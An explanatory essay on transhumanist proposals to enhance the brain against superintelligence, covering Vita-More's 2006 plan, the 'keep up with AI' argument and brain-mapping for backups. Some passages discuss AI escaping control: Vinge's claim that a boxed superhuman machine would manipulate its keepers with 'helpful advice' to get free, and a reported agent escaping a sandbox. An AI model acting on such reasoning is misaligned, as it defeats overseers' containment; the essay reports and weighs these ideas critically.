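# Transhumanist proposals to enhance the human brain in response to superintelligence: backups, error-corrected memory and direct network links

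## Natasha Vita-More's 2006 proposal for the brain

Transhumanism is a movement that favours using technology to extend human lifespan and abilities beyond their present limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, and an organised movement formed in California during the 1980s and 1990s. Longer life has always been a central aim, but many transhumanists also expect superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some of them conclude that people should improve their own brains in response.

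The artist and designer Natasha Vita-More gave an early statement of that conclusion in a short essay, *Strategic Sustainable Brain* (2006). She argued that the human brain is too fragile to go on in its present state, and proposed giving it a backup system, error correction for memory, a direct link to computer networks and what she called remote neural access. Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have made related and much better-known arguments, but her essay is still a good place to start because it lists all the upgrades in a single paragraph. The essay contains little beyond that list, so judging the proposal is largely a matter of asking what each item could mean.

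The brain works through neurons, cells that carry electrical signals, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. They grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think that memories lie largely in those changes. Most regions of the brain also have two-way connections with other regions, as Bess explains in *Appendix B*, an overview of the brain's architecture. A region that sends a signal soon receives signals back that alter its own activity, so anyone who proposes to copy or replace one part of the brain has to account for the rest.

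A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer and records signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Futurists were discussing the idea well before 2006. Cartwright and Finkelstein (2002), two psychologists at McGill University, described a "symbionic mind", a direct neural interface between the brain and its surroundings, and speculated that it would one day send virtual-reality information wirelessly to the cortex. They had presented the idea to the World Future Society in 1999.

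### The author and the occasion

Vita-More came to transhumanism from art. She took a fine arts degree in Memphis in 1973 and worked in film and cable television. In her *CV*, Vita-More (2023) dates her first transhumanist statement to 1983 and counts herself among the movement's pioneers. In the first half of the 2000s she was president of the Extropy Institute, which organised early transhumanist conferences. She later edited *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), a collection of the movement's main texts, with the philosopher Max More. From 2018 to 2024 she was executive director of Humanity+, an international transhumanist organisation.

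Vita-More has never claimed to be a neuroscientist, and the Lifeboat Foundation, in *Dr. Natasha Vita-More*, calls her "not a seasoned scientist but more of an innovator who produces projects". One of those projects, years after the essay, was an experiment on memory. As Chace recounts in *Natasha Vita-More*, Vita-More trained young roundworms, animals with 302 neurons and no brain, to associate an odour with food. She then preserved them at very low temperature, revived them and found that they had kept the association.

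Vita-More finished a master's degree in future studies at the University of Houston in 2006. Her thesis was a strategic plan for a non-profit organisation, which is probably much of the reason her essay on the brain is also a strategic plan.

The essay appeared on 27 March 2006 in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*. It was one of eleven by members of a task force that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had set up to study the social effects of molecular manufacturing, the still hypothetical technique of building products with atomic precision. In its announcement, *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), the Center promised readers "a peek under the lid of Pandora's box". Its directors, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, told the trade newsletter NanoNews-Now that the task force wanted to define the challenge fully before drawing conclusions about policy, and that the first essays were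 meant to identify and define "specific concerns".

Vita-More's essay opens with a line labelled "Concern", which reads "Convincing society that the brain needs to keep up with the changes ahead." Her stated aim is therefore to persuade. Nobody had asked her for an engineering design, so it would be unreasonable to fault her for not providing one, but persuading people to adopt something usually involves explaining what it is.

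### The argument of the essay

Vita-More calls the brain vulnerable because the skull can be penetrated, thinking itself loses information, and brain tissue, including the white matter that connects its regions, is in constant danger of breakdown, infection and disease.

All three claims are true, but they have been true for as long as people have existed. Vita-More sees this difficulty and asks whether it is really necessary to act now. She answers by listing recent changes. People are living longer, and more activists support life extension. Economic reports predict more research into nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing. Programmers are working on superintelligence, and conservative organisations have begun to publish warnings about it.

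Only the first of these directly concerns the brain's condition. Longer lives give degenerative disease more time to damage the brain, which is a good reason to want better treatments whatever happens with computers. The other items are evidence that interest in certain technologies is growing, but not that the technologies are coming. Vita-More is fairly careful about superintelligence. She concedes that "it is not a current threat" and claims only that people will soon need to keep up with it.

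From these pressures she derives three aims for the brain's strategy:

1. to enhance its performance and sustainability, so as to meet the needs of people who live longer;
2. to compete with emerging superintelligence;
3. to enhance its cognitive capabilities, so as to deal with the problems of an increasingly complex world.

Vita-More treats these aims as parts of one strategy, but they require quite different things. The first is largely a matter of therapy, which restores a lost ability, and doctors could recognize success in people of ninety or a hundred who still remember and reason well. The third requires enhancement, which raises an ability above the normal human range, though even a modest gain would count as progress. Competition with superintelligence is a much stranger goal because the rival is improving too, so no fixed amount of improvement in the brain could guarantee success.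 A reader might well accept the aim of healthy old age and have no interest in the competition. Vita-More never matches particular upgrades to particular aims, so it is hard to tell how much of her list would still be justified if one aim were dropped.

In the middle of the essay, Vita-More suggests thinking about what the brain needs by imagining it as a fictional character or a business. She chooses the business and writes an "Executive Statement" for it in the language of a company prospectus. In the statement, the brain's mission is to serve its cells, and its central operating system is in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It considers itself to be in the communications market, where its competitors, superintelligence and "friendly" artificial intelligence, are taking its customers. Encephalitis and dementia are reducing its affiliates' resources, which has created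 "an immense demand for increased memory". The brain promotes its services as "100% man-made", unlike those of its competitors.

The fictional statement presents the upgrades in two sentences, as the company's expansion plans. The brain will add a backup system to improve its faltering memory and expand to "direct mind-linkup" with ubiquitous computing networks, meaning computers built into the surroundings everywhere. It will also add "error-correction memory replay" and a global Net connection with remote neural access and a security protocol. It will eliminate the degenerative processes that hinder a healthy life.

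Two of these items are more modest than they look. Alzheimer's researchers also aim to remove degenerative processes, and one can support that aim without sympathizing with transhumanism. Vita-More wants the backup for failing memory, and she does not claim in this essay that it would let anyone survive the death of the brain.

Outside the fiction, Vita-More insists that the statement contains "tangible elements" and that brains do need protection and improvement. But she leaves open "how much augmentation is actually needed" and whether it should be invasive, so her proposal as stated would cover both a drug that slows dementia and a surgical implant with a network connection.

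The proposal drew little response in 2006. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation with which Vita-More had ties, listed the title among the eleven in *Long-term nanotech explored in CRN essays* without comment. In *A Brain for the Long Run*, posted that May on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, the blogger was "basically in agreement" but "more of a first things first type", and put neurodegeneration first. Future medicine might replace the rest of the body, the blogger wrote, but people would have to become very good at repairing the brain in place, "or building a better alternative". The blogger's own remarks do not mention competition with superintelligence.

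### The Lifeboat version

A second version of the plan is on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit organisation that wants humanity to adopt genetics, nanotechnology and robotics safely. Vita-More's *The Strategic Brain* uses the same business metaphor and many of the same sentences, but is looser and jokier. In it, the thalamus is an executive assistant that spends its time on the phone and surfing the net when it should be working, and the cerebellum complains about heavy lifting.

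It is unclear which version came first. The Lifeboat text has no date. Its byline describes Vita-More as a member of the foundation's scientific advisory board, and a blogger who had just accepted a seat on that board named her as a member on 19 April 2006 (metamagician3000, 2006, *Lifeboat Foundation*). That is consistent with a text from 2006 or later, but someone could have added the byline to an older text. In both versions, the brain starts its new plan in 2006. Vita-More's *Selected Publications* lists the journal essay but not the Lifeboat text. It is therefore safest to treat them as two versions of one plan and to draw no conclusions about how her thinking developed between them.

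The most important difference is that the Lifeboat text proposes a far more demanding backup than the journal does. According to the Lifeboat text, the brain is vulnerable to disease and accident, but it is "primarily vulnerable because it is not backed-up". A daily backup would not be enough in this proposal, and the copying has to be continuous "to preserve every thought". An aid for faltering memory might only need to store names, faces and appointments, and a person could choose what to store. A record of every thought would need a device that reads the relevant activity of the whole brain without pause and has some way of telling which activity amounts to a thought.

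Vita-More's list of upgrades also includes "embedded high-throughput contradiction detectors", which she does not explain. Presumably they would check a great many beliefs at once and quickly alert the owner when a new belief conflicted with an old one. It is unclear whether they would then resolve the conflict or leave that to the owner.

Vita-More's attitude to superintelligence also differs. She now calls the prospect of supercomputers outperforming the brain "a very big threat", whereas in the journal she had denied that the threat was current. She lists superintelligences among the aggressive new competitors, but the last of her five strategic priorities under "Competitive Edge in the Marketplace" is "Collaborate with emerging superintelligences." Businesses often work with their competitors, so the two positions do not contradict each other. But a brain that collaborates with a superintelligence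 does not have to match it, only to contribute something the machine lacks. If collaboration is realistic, keeping pace becomes much less urgent, and Vita-More does not discuss how the two priorities fit together. She also raises the possibility of selecting what works, discarding the rest and regrouping as a new enterprise under a new name, which may mean giving up on the biological brain.

Under the plan's other main heading, "Health and Longevity", Vita-More advises the reader to eat well, sleep, keep the mind active, and avoid stress and negative thoughts. These are the only measures in either version that anyone could have carried out in 2006.

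### The Metabrain of Primo Posthuman

Much of the wording of both plans predates 2006 and goes back to Primo Posthuman, Vita-More's conceptual design for a future human body. Her CV dates the design to 1996, while *Life Expansion*, her doctoral thesis (Vita-More, 2012), labels an image of it "1997, 2011". An early profile, the Foresight Institute's *Natasha Vita-More*, lists a version named "Primo 3M+ 2001" as her most recent project. By February 2002, Kurzweil's website had a detailed description titled *Radical body design “Primo Posthuman”* (2002).

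The description parodies a car advertisement. Primo offers "More comfort, better performance, lower price." The description includes a warranty against genetic defects, a replacement body on request, and a chart comparing the new model with the twentieth-century one. Vita-More credits collaborators including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas.

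Primo's brain is called the "Metabrain". Its features include error-corrected memory replay, a global Net connection with remote neural access and a security protocol, and the contradiction detectors also found in the Lifeboat plan. Its short-term memory "remains functional even if tipsy". It has 100 quadrillion synapses, a thousand times the 100 trillion in the ordinary human brain, and its "nano-optical" neurons process thoughts a million times faster than biological ones.

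| Feature | Primo Posthuman | *Strategic Sustainable Brain* | *The Strategic Brain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Nanotech data storage, but no backup as such | Yes, for faltering memory | Yes, continuous, for every thought |
| Error-corrected memory replay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct "mind-linkup" to computing networks | Net connection only | Yes | Yes |
| Remote neural access behind a security protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
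| Contradiction detectors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Removal of degenerative processes | An "ageless" body | Yes | A hoped-for genetic discovery |
| Collaboration with superintelligences | No, though AI designs part of the brain | No | Yes |

The backup is the main addition to the old list, but transhumanists had already discussed the idea. In *The Death of Death* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes predicted that devices first built to repair brain injuries would eventually allow the "backing up of memories, thoughts and personalities".

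The Metabrain in the 2002 description is an artificial organ. Vita-More describes part of it as a "prosthetic neo-neocortex", designed by AI and interwoven with microscopic robots. The 2006 plans give the same features to the brain that people already have, which makes them much harder to supply. An engineer who designs a memory from scratch can store redundant data alongside each item and use it later to detect and repair damage, as computers routinely do. But nobody stored redundant data for a living person's childhood memories when they formed, or at least none that an engineer could read. Network access is also harder to provide, because a biological brain has no port of the kind a designer could build into an artificial organ, so any link must connect to its cells. In the journal essay, Vita-More does foresee that people will one day choose a synthetic brain over a biological one, but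 she places that further in the future and does not present it as a condition for the upgrades.

Primo drew far more attention than the essay. *Natasha Vita-More*, a short biography from the art and science organisation Leonardo, lists features on Primo in *Wired*, *The New York Times* and *U.S. News & World Report*, among others. Primo is conceptual art, so it does not need to be feasible. The problem is that Vita-More reuses phrases from its mock advertisement, without further explanation, in a plan she wants society to take seriously.

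### What is missing

None of the three texts contains a mechanism, cost, delivery date or test for any of the upgrades. Vita-More doesn't say what a backup would record, such as the connections between neurons or their moment-to-moment activity, or how anyone would restore a lost memory. "Error-correction memory replay" might mean that a device plays a stored recording to its owner, or that it finds and repairs a faulty memory inside the brain, which would require a very different machine. "Remote neural access" could mean access to someone's brain from a distance or access from that brain to distant things. The security protocol matters much more in the first case, but she mentions it without describing it.

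In the journal essay, Vita-More describes trends "five to ten years in the future", or 2011 to 2016, in technologies for building better brains in general, but she does not promise any item on the list by then. As part of its joke, the Lifeboat version says the brain will work with supercomputers and a company named Uploads, Inc. during 2007 and add ten kinds of augmentation in 2008.

Vita-More could have outlined tests without much difficulty. To test a memory backup, for example, researchers could make an independent record of what a patient knew, wait until the patient had lost some of it, restore it from the device and compare the result with the record. She says that a strategy for the brain needs a vision, goals, an action plan and "a means for measuring the success of the plan". The essay has the vision and the goals, but it proposes no way to measure success, even for the one goal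 it calls measurable, which is convincing other people to prepare.

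## The argument that people must be enhanced to keep up with machines

Vita-More takes it for granted that the brain has to compete with superintelligence, and she never explains what would happen to people who fell behind. Other advocates have told their readers a good deal more about that. None of them sets the case out formally, but most of what they say fits an argument with five premises:

1. Machines will outperform unaided human brains.
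2. People whom machines outperform will lose control, work or standing.
3. Technology can improve human brains enough to prevent that loss.
4. It can do so in time.
5. The improved person will keep what mattered about the original one.

The conclusion that people should enhance their brains doesn't quite follow from the five premises, because someone could accept them all and still prefer another way of preventing the loss, such as making the machines safe or declining to build them. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that nothing else would prevent the loss as well. Several advocates defend that premise.

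### What "keeping up" could mean

Someone who wants to keep up with machines might want to be about as good as they are at whatever they do. She might only want to supervise them, which means understanding their work well enough to notice and stop a mistake. Or she might want a share of what they produce, such as medicines, money and free time.

Matching machines is by far the most demanding of these goals, since the enhancement has to be as large as the gap between human and machine abilities. Supervising machines may require much less. Most people can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved themselves, although anyone who is not a good programmer can miss a flaw in a long computer program. Sharing in the benefits may require no change to the brain at all. A patient does not need to understand the chemistry to take a drug that an AI system designed.

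So an argument that supports one goal may not support another. This is easy to miss because the same advocate often appeals to more than one goal.

### From Vinge to Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the classic version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, or from computers and networks that extended human intelligence until their users counted as superhuman. He called the second approach intelligence amplification and expected it to be easier, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved."

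Most of the projects he recommended were modest, such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, network access away from the desk, and software that made groups work better together. He thought a slow direct link to the brain might be feasible and would help stroke patients, but that adding a fast connection to the brain's existing paths would be vastly harder. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. If he was right, no adult now alive could use the fastest kind of link.

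Vinge, who did most to popularise the idea of amplification, hoped it would be safer than AI but ended up unconvinced. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on a human mind. These objections are a serious problem for anyone who treats enhancement as the safe alternative.

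Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, had fewer doubts. In 2002 he let surgeons implant electrodes in a nerve in his arm, and he has warned that people who refuse to upgrade will be the chimpanzees of the future. The humans in that comparison are enhanced people, so the danger to those who refuse comes at least partly from enhancement itself.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will merge with machines, largely through microscopic robots that connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud. He has since become an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to reach the brain with inhaled nanoparticles. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," he said at its annual forum, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building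 Brain Interface*. He also said that the whole point of humans is to "expand who we are". His recommendation depends little on the premise about loss, because he thinks enhancement is worth having even if machines threaten nobody.

### Musk and Neuralink

Elon Musk's case for enhancing people depends heavily on the threat from AI. In 2016 he told a technology conference that people would be like house cats beside advanced AI, and in the same year he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that *Homo sapiens* pushed other primates into very small habitats once it became much smarter than them, and that machines might do the same to us. Neuralink's long-term aim was "to achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on intelligence. He thought the technology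 was probably about a decade away.

Neuralink's first products are medical. At a presentation in July 2019, described in Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*, Musk said that the company was meant to cure major illnesses and eventually to protect "humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI". He also said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast brain-computer link would let them "go along for the ride". A benign AI would not take control by force, so being left behind must mean losing something else, perhaps a part in what happens next.

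In a 2017 interview, Musk gave his fullest explanation of how a link to a computer would keep people in control (quoted in Bashkansky, 2026, *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*). He said that if the symbiosis were tight enough, the AI would not be "other" but "would be you", and it would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion and memory. Teslarati reported that he said on another occasion that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

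The "maybe" is appropriate, because the cortex serves limbic drives much of the time but also overrules them, as when someone keeps to a diet. If an AI stood in the same relation to the cortex, it could presumably overrule the person too. Shaikh reports in *Elon Musk Wants Neuralink to Tackle Neck and Back Pain* that Musk has predicted "Super intelligence will hack your limbic system." It is unclear how he thinks that would happen, but a direct connection to the brain does not seem like the obvious protection against it.

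Musk has continued to make bold claims in 2026. At Davos in January he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of the year and would "definitely" arrive by the next, according to Business Today's *AI smarter than any human is coming by next year* (2026). In June he reportedly claimed that Neuralink could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities". The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) includes this claim alongside promises of restored speech, sight and walking.

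Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, had more ordinary reasons. An accident had paralysed him from the neck down. Vance writes in *The Merge* that he wanted to use a computer and play video games again and hoped the experiment would help others, though he also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg.

### Koch's crash programme and Horgan's answer

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, then director of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, made a similar case in a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* essay, "To Keep Up With AI, We'll Need High-Tech Brains". Koch thought that a real increase in brain power would require devices that monitor and control individual neurons, and that stimulating the brain from outside the skull would not be enough. He imagined people acquiring skills and facts without trying, and two or more brains joining into a single conscious mind. He called for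 a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and durable devices.

In Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, the science journalist John Horgan replied that Koch had ignored hackers and governments, who might use implants to read or control minds. His main objection was that nobody was close to being able to do what Koch described. Researchers had tried neurotechnology on mental illness for more than half a century with little success. They also did not know the neural code, the rules by which activity in neurons becomes perceptions, memories and decisions. Koch had once told Horgan that the code for hearing differs from the code for smell and that there may be no universal principle behind them.

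Horgan's reply is a strong objection to instant learning, because a device that wrote the ability to fly a helicopter into someone's brain would have to know how that particular brain stores such skills. It is a weaker objection to devices that read out an intended movement, because engineers can train software on one patient's recordings without knowing any general code. The reply therefore undermines most of what Koch's argument about keeping up with machines relies on, but leaves some of the medical programme intact.

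Koch also worried about work. He told Horgan that automation would displace 3.5 million drivers because it was "safer, cheaper and quicker", and he doubted that they could all become programmers. An implant seems unlikely to help them. A haulage company that has replaced its drivers with cheaper software would have no reason to rehire them once they had implants. The implant would have to qualify them for some other job that software could not also do more cheaply.

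### Altman's merge and Merge Labs

Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, published his version of the argument, *The Merge*, in 2017. He wrote that people had already begun to merge with machines, because phones, social media and search engines were steering what they did, felt and thought. He added that the process might continue through electrodes in the brain or through close friendship with a chatbot. Befriending a chatbot does not in itself make a person cleverer, so a merge in Altman's sense need not be an enhancement.

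He nevertheless thought that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species will conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better to form one team whose members care about each other. The alternative was for humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.

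Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that this "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". That seems right, since connecting a person to a machine does not by itself make the machine care about her. Hudson also doubted that the merge had begun. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, agrees with Altman that it has, but is alarmed that so many people are getting used to the idea of digitising humanity.

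Altman later co-founded Merge Labs to pursue the merge. The company announced its launch in January 2026, with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI gave the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience" and said that brain-computer interfaces would offer anyone a natural way to interact with AI. OpenAI did not mention a conflict between species.

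The founders made a similar case in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Thinking about the arrival of AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, had convinced Alex Blania that a brain device was "equally important as AGI itself because it makes this technology meaningful to us". His co-founder Sumner Norman said that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", so devices that restore patients' lost functions would eventually provide new ones. The company plans to begin with medical trials and hopes to reach the general public later. As of October 2026, it had not explained which clinical or commercial applications it would offer, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

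Neuralink and Merge Labs both expect to treat patients first, but they were founded for rather different reasons. Musk wanted protection from AI, while Blania mostly wants people to get more out of it.

| Advocate | What people stand to lose | Remedy | Main sense of "keeping up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Control, perhaps survival | Networks and closer interfaces | Ability |
| Warwick | Standing beside enhanced people | Implants | Ability |
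| Kurzweil | Little, since he mostly expects gains | Microscopic robots in the brain | Ability |
| Musk | Control, or a part in the future | Fast implants | All three at different times |
| Koch | Work and social stability | Implants that reach single neurons | Ability |
| Altman, 2017 | Dominance, after a conflict | A merge of almost any kind | A place on the same team |
| Merge Labs | A meaningful experience of AI | Interfaces with little or no surgery | Sharing in the benefits |

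Bashkansky, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 for the neurotechnology company Conduit, puts more weight on control. Conduit wants to turn brain activity into text with a headband, and she calls the result "literally a human-in-the-loop vision of the future". But in the morning she imagines in 2027, the software automatically sends her thoughts to an AI agent. While she makes coffee, a passing thought about a lunch appointment prompts the agent to start work on a plot she never asked for. This would be a quick way to give instructions, but it would not obviously help her check what the agent did with them, and she might also have to check instructions she did not know she had given.

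### Do weaker minds always lose control?

The argument assumes that people lose something important when machines outperform them. Without that premise, progress in AI would give nobody a reason to have brain surgery. Musk supports the premise with his comparison to apes, which does show that a large gap in ability can be disastrous for the weaker side. But humans displaced gorillas partly because they were cleverer and partly because they wanted the land, and gorillas had no say in what humans were like or what they valued.

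People have some influence over what machines are like. Altman's version of the argument allows for this, because he predicts conflict only where both sides want the same thing and only one can have it. Whether an AI system will seek dominance depends on its goals. A very capable system could have goals that suit its users, which is a reason to doubt that loss of control is inevitable. The risk remains, however, because designers could give a system the wrong goals without noticing.

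Less able people often control more able ones. Shareholders employ engineers whose work they could not do, and ministers direct scientists. They can do this because they can dismiss people, sue them or ask a rival expert for a second opinion. But Vinge thought that a truly superhuman machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and it might well find a way around all of those checks.

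Control can also fail long before machines surpass people at everything. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Better containment might have prevented the escape, but giving people enhanced brains and direct network links probably would not have.

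The premise is more convincing about work. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri expects AI to become better and cheaper than humans at most tasks, which would deprive people of their main source of income and any meaning and status they get from their jobs. He also expects AI to create enormous wealth. Whether displaced workers end up poor would then depend largely on who receives that wealth, and a government could redistribute it without enhancing anyone's brain. Money would not replace the lost meaning and status so easily, although people kept playing chess after computers became better at it.

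Musk now seems less certain that being surpassed is a defeat. He has long warned that humanity may be only a bootloader for machine intelligence, but in October 2026 he recast the comparison and suggested that humanity might succeed by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He still worries about safety, but if starting up our successors would count as a success, the case for keeping pace with them is much weaker than it was when he founded Neuralink.

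### Safe machines, or limits on building them

If the danger is that machines will escape control, the natural response is to make them safe or not build the dangerous ones. Either would be less strange than rebuilding the human brain, but advocates of enhancement have mostly replied that neither will work.

Vinge gave the most detailed reply. He thought that laws against superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else built them first, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage. He thought confining the machine would also fail, and compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He also argued that strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable than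 its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

The AI policy writer Dean Ball adds a political objection in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He thinks limits would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and suspects that humanity will "roll the dice" instead. He expects a faster merging of people and machines to be one of the things that let humans keep control of the world.

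These replies show that limits would be difficult and costly, but not that enhancement would do better. Competitive pressure also works against a merge, because a company that lets its machine act alone may beat one whose machine has to wait for a person, however good that person's implant. Connecting a brain to an unsafe machine doesn't make the machine safe, so advocates of the merge need safe AI at least as much as everyone else does.

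Altman has also changed his position. In 2017 he wrote that superhuman AI was going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first, although he called for worldwide coordination. On 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far machines may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so Vinge's worry about competition still applies.

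Under this plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. People would then enhance themselves to safely allow more capable machines, rather than to catch up with machines that nobody can restrain. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, which is the supervisory sense of keeping up. An implant that helped someone follow a model's reasoning might raise that limit, but so might better monitoring software, which engineers could test on thousands of cases and replace overnight if it failed.

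## Making a backup of a brain

A backup is a copy that someone makes while the original still works, stores elsewhere and restores when the original fails. To back up a brain, an engineer would have to decide what to record, capture it, store it and restore it to a brain or a computer. Vita-More described none of these steps in *Strategic Sustainable Brain*. Since then, neuroscientists have become much better at capturing the structure of brain tissue, but they have made far less progress on restoring anything from what they capture.

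### What to record

The cheapest option is to record a person's life without examining their brain. People already do this with diaries, photographs, messages and lifelogs (automatic records of what someone sees, hears and does). Some transhumanists call a large collection of these records a "mindfile" and hope that future software will use it to imitate the person who compiled it.

An outside record is the only backup people can make today, and it does part of what Vita-More wanted. Someone who has forgotten a colleague's name can look it up, but she is relearning it from a document, which contains only what somebody recorded.

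Imitating the person is a much more ambitious use of the same material. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) consider a language model trained on someone's diary. It might copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent an answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. They call such a model a simulation, meaning that it matches the original's outputs without reproducing their causes. An emulation would produce the same outputs through the same internal causes, so it would either retrieve the childhood memory or report that there was none.

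Lengthening the record, as a defender of mindfiles could suggest, would not make it a backup of a person's memory. A camera worn from birth would show what happened at her fifth birthday party, but not what she noticed at the time or still remembers as an adult, which is what the backup is supposed to contain.

A backup could record either the brain's structure or its activity. A structural copy would include a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and their connections, and whatever else turns out to matter, such as the strength of each connection. An activity recording would log which neurons fired and when.

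Long-term memories seem to depend on structure. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point to operations in which surgeons cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation. The brain's electrical activity can cease, yet patients keep their old memories, so ongoing activity cannot be what stores them. A passing thought is presumably a pattern of activity, and much of it may leave no lasting trace. Vita-More's journal essay is about failing memory, so its proposal seems to require a structural copy. In her Lifeboat text, she asks for a continuous backup of "every thought", which requires recording activity as well.

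### From tissue to map

The method for mapping every connection in a piece of brain has changed little in outline since the first worm connectome in 1986. Researchers preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each cell from one slice to the next.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known human example. Surgeons treating a 45-year-old woman for epilepsy had to remove a small piece of healthy-looking cortex to reach a diseased area beneath it. A team led from Harvard and Google fixed the tissue quickly, stained it with heavy metals to make the cell membranes visible, and set it in resin. A machine then cut 5,019 slices averaging 34 nanometres thick, roughly two thousand times thinner than a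 human hair. An electron microscope with 61 beams photographed every slice in pixels four nanometres wide, fine enough to show individual synapses.

Software aligned the pictures and traced the cells. A neural network started from a point inside a cell and filled outwards until it reached the cell's edge, like a three-dimensional version of the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. The program can mistakenly break one neuron into several pieces or join two neurons that only touch. Settings that produce fewer breaks tend to produce more false joins. Shapson-Coe and colleagues checked 104 neurons by hand in their preferred version of the map, and each needed on average 504 repairs to breaks and 257 to false joins.

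A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each needed that many repairs, a proofreader working nonstop at one repair per second would take about two million years. Software has improved since then, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods cut the most important error rates by a factor of ten or more. That is a large gain for anyone mapping a cubic millimetre, but still leaves an impractical amount of work for a whole human brain.

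The software also missed about 11% of the excitatory synapses in the human sample and 35% of the inhibitory ones. Excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. The team corrected for these errors when estimating totals, but a copy of a person's memories needs the right connections in the right places, which a statistical correction cannot supply. Nobody knows how many connections can be wrong before a memory is lost, though brains lose cells throughout life without obviously losing a memory each time.

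### What researchers have mapped

The largest animals with complete, proofread connectomes are adult fruit flies. Researchers finished the connectome of a female's brain in 2024 and of a male's brain and nerve cord in 2025. They have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, but people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* compares the human fragment, which is about as large, to half a grain of rice.

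| Tissue | Volume (mm³) | Neurons | Synapses | Raw images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly, brain | About 0.04 | About 130,000 to 140,000 | | About 106 terabytes |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 0.054 | About 166,000 | | |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | About 1 | About 120,000 | 523 million | Over 2 petabytes |
| Human temporal cortex | 1.05 | About 16,000 | 150 million | 1.4 petabytes |
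| Whole human brain, not yet mapped | About 1.2 million | About 86 billion | About 100 trillion | About 1.7 zettabytes (calculated below) |

The cost of mapping a brain's connections has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. This is probably too low at current prices, because human neurons take longer to trace. They are much larger and have more elaborate branches than those of larval zebrafish.

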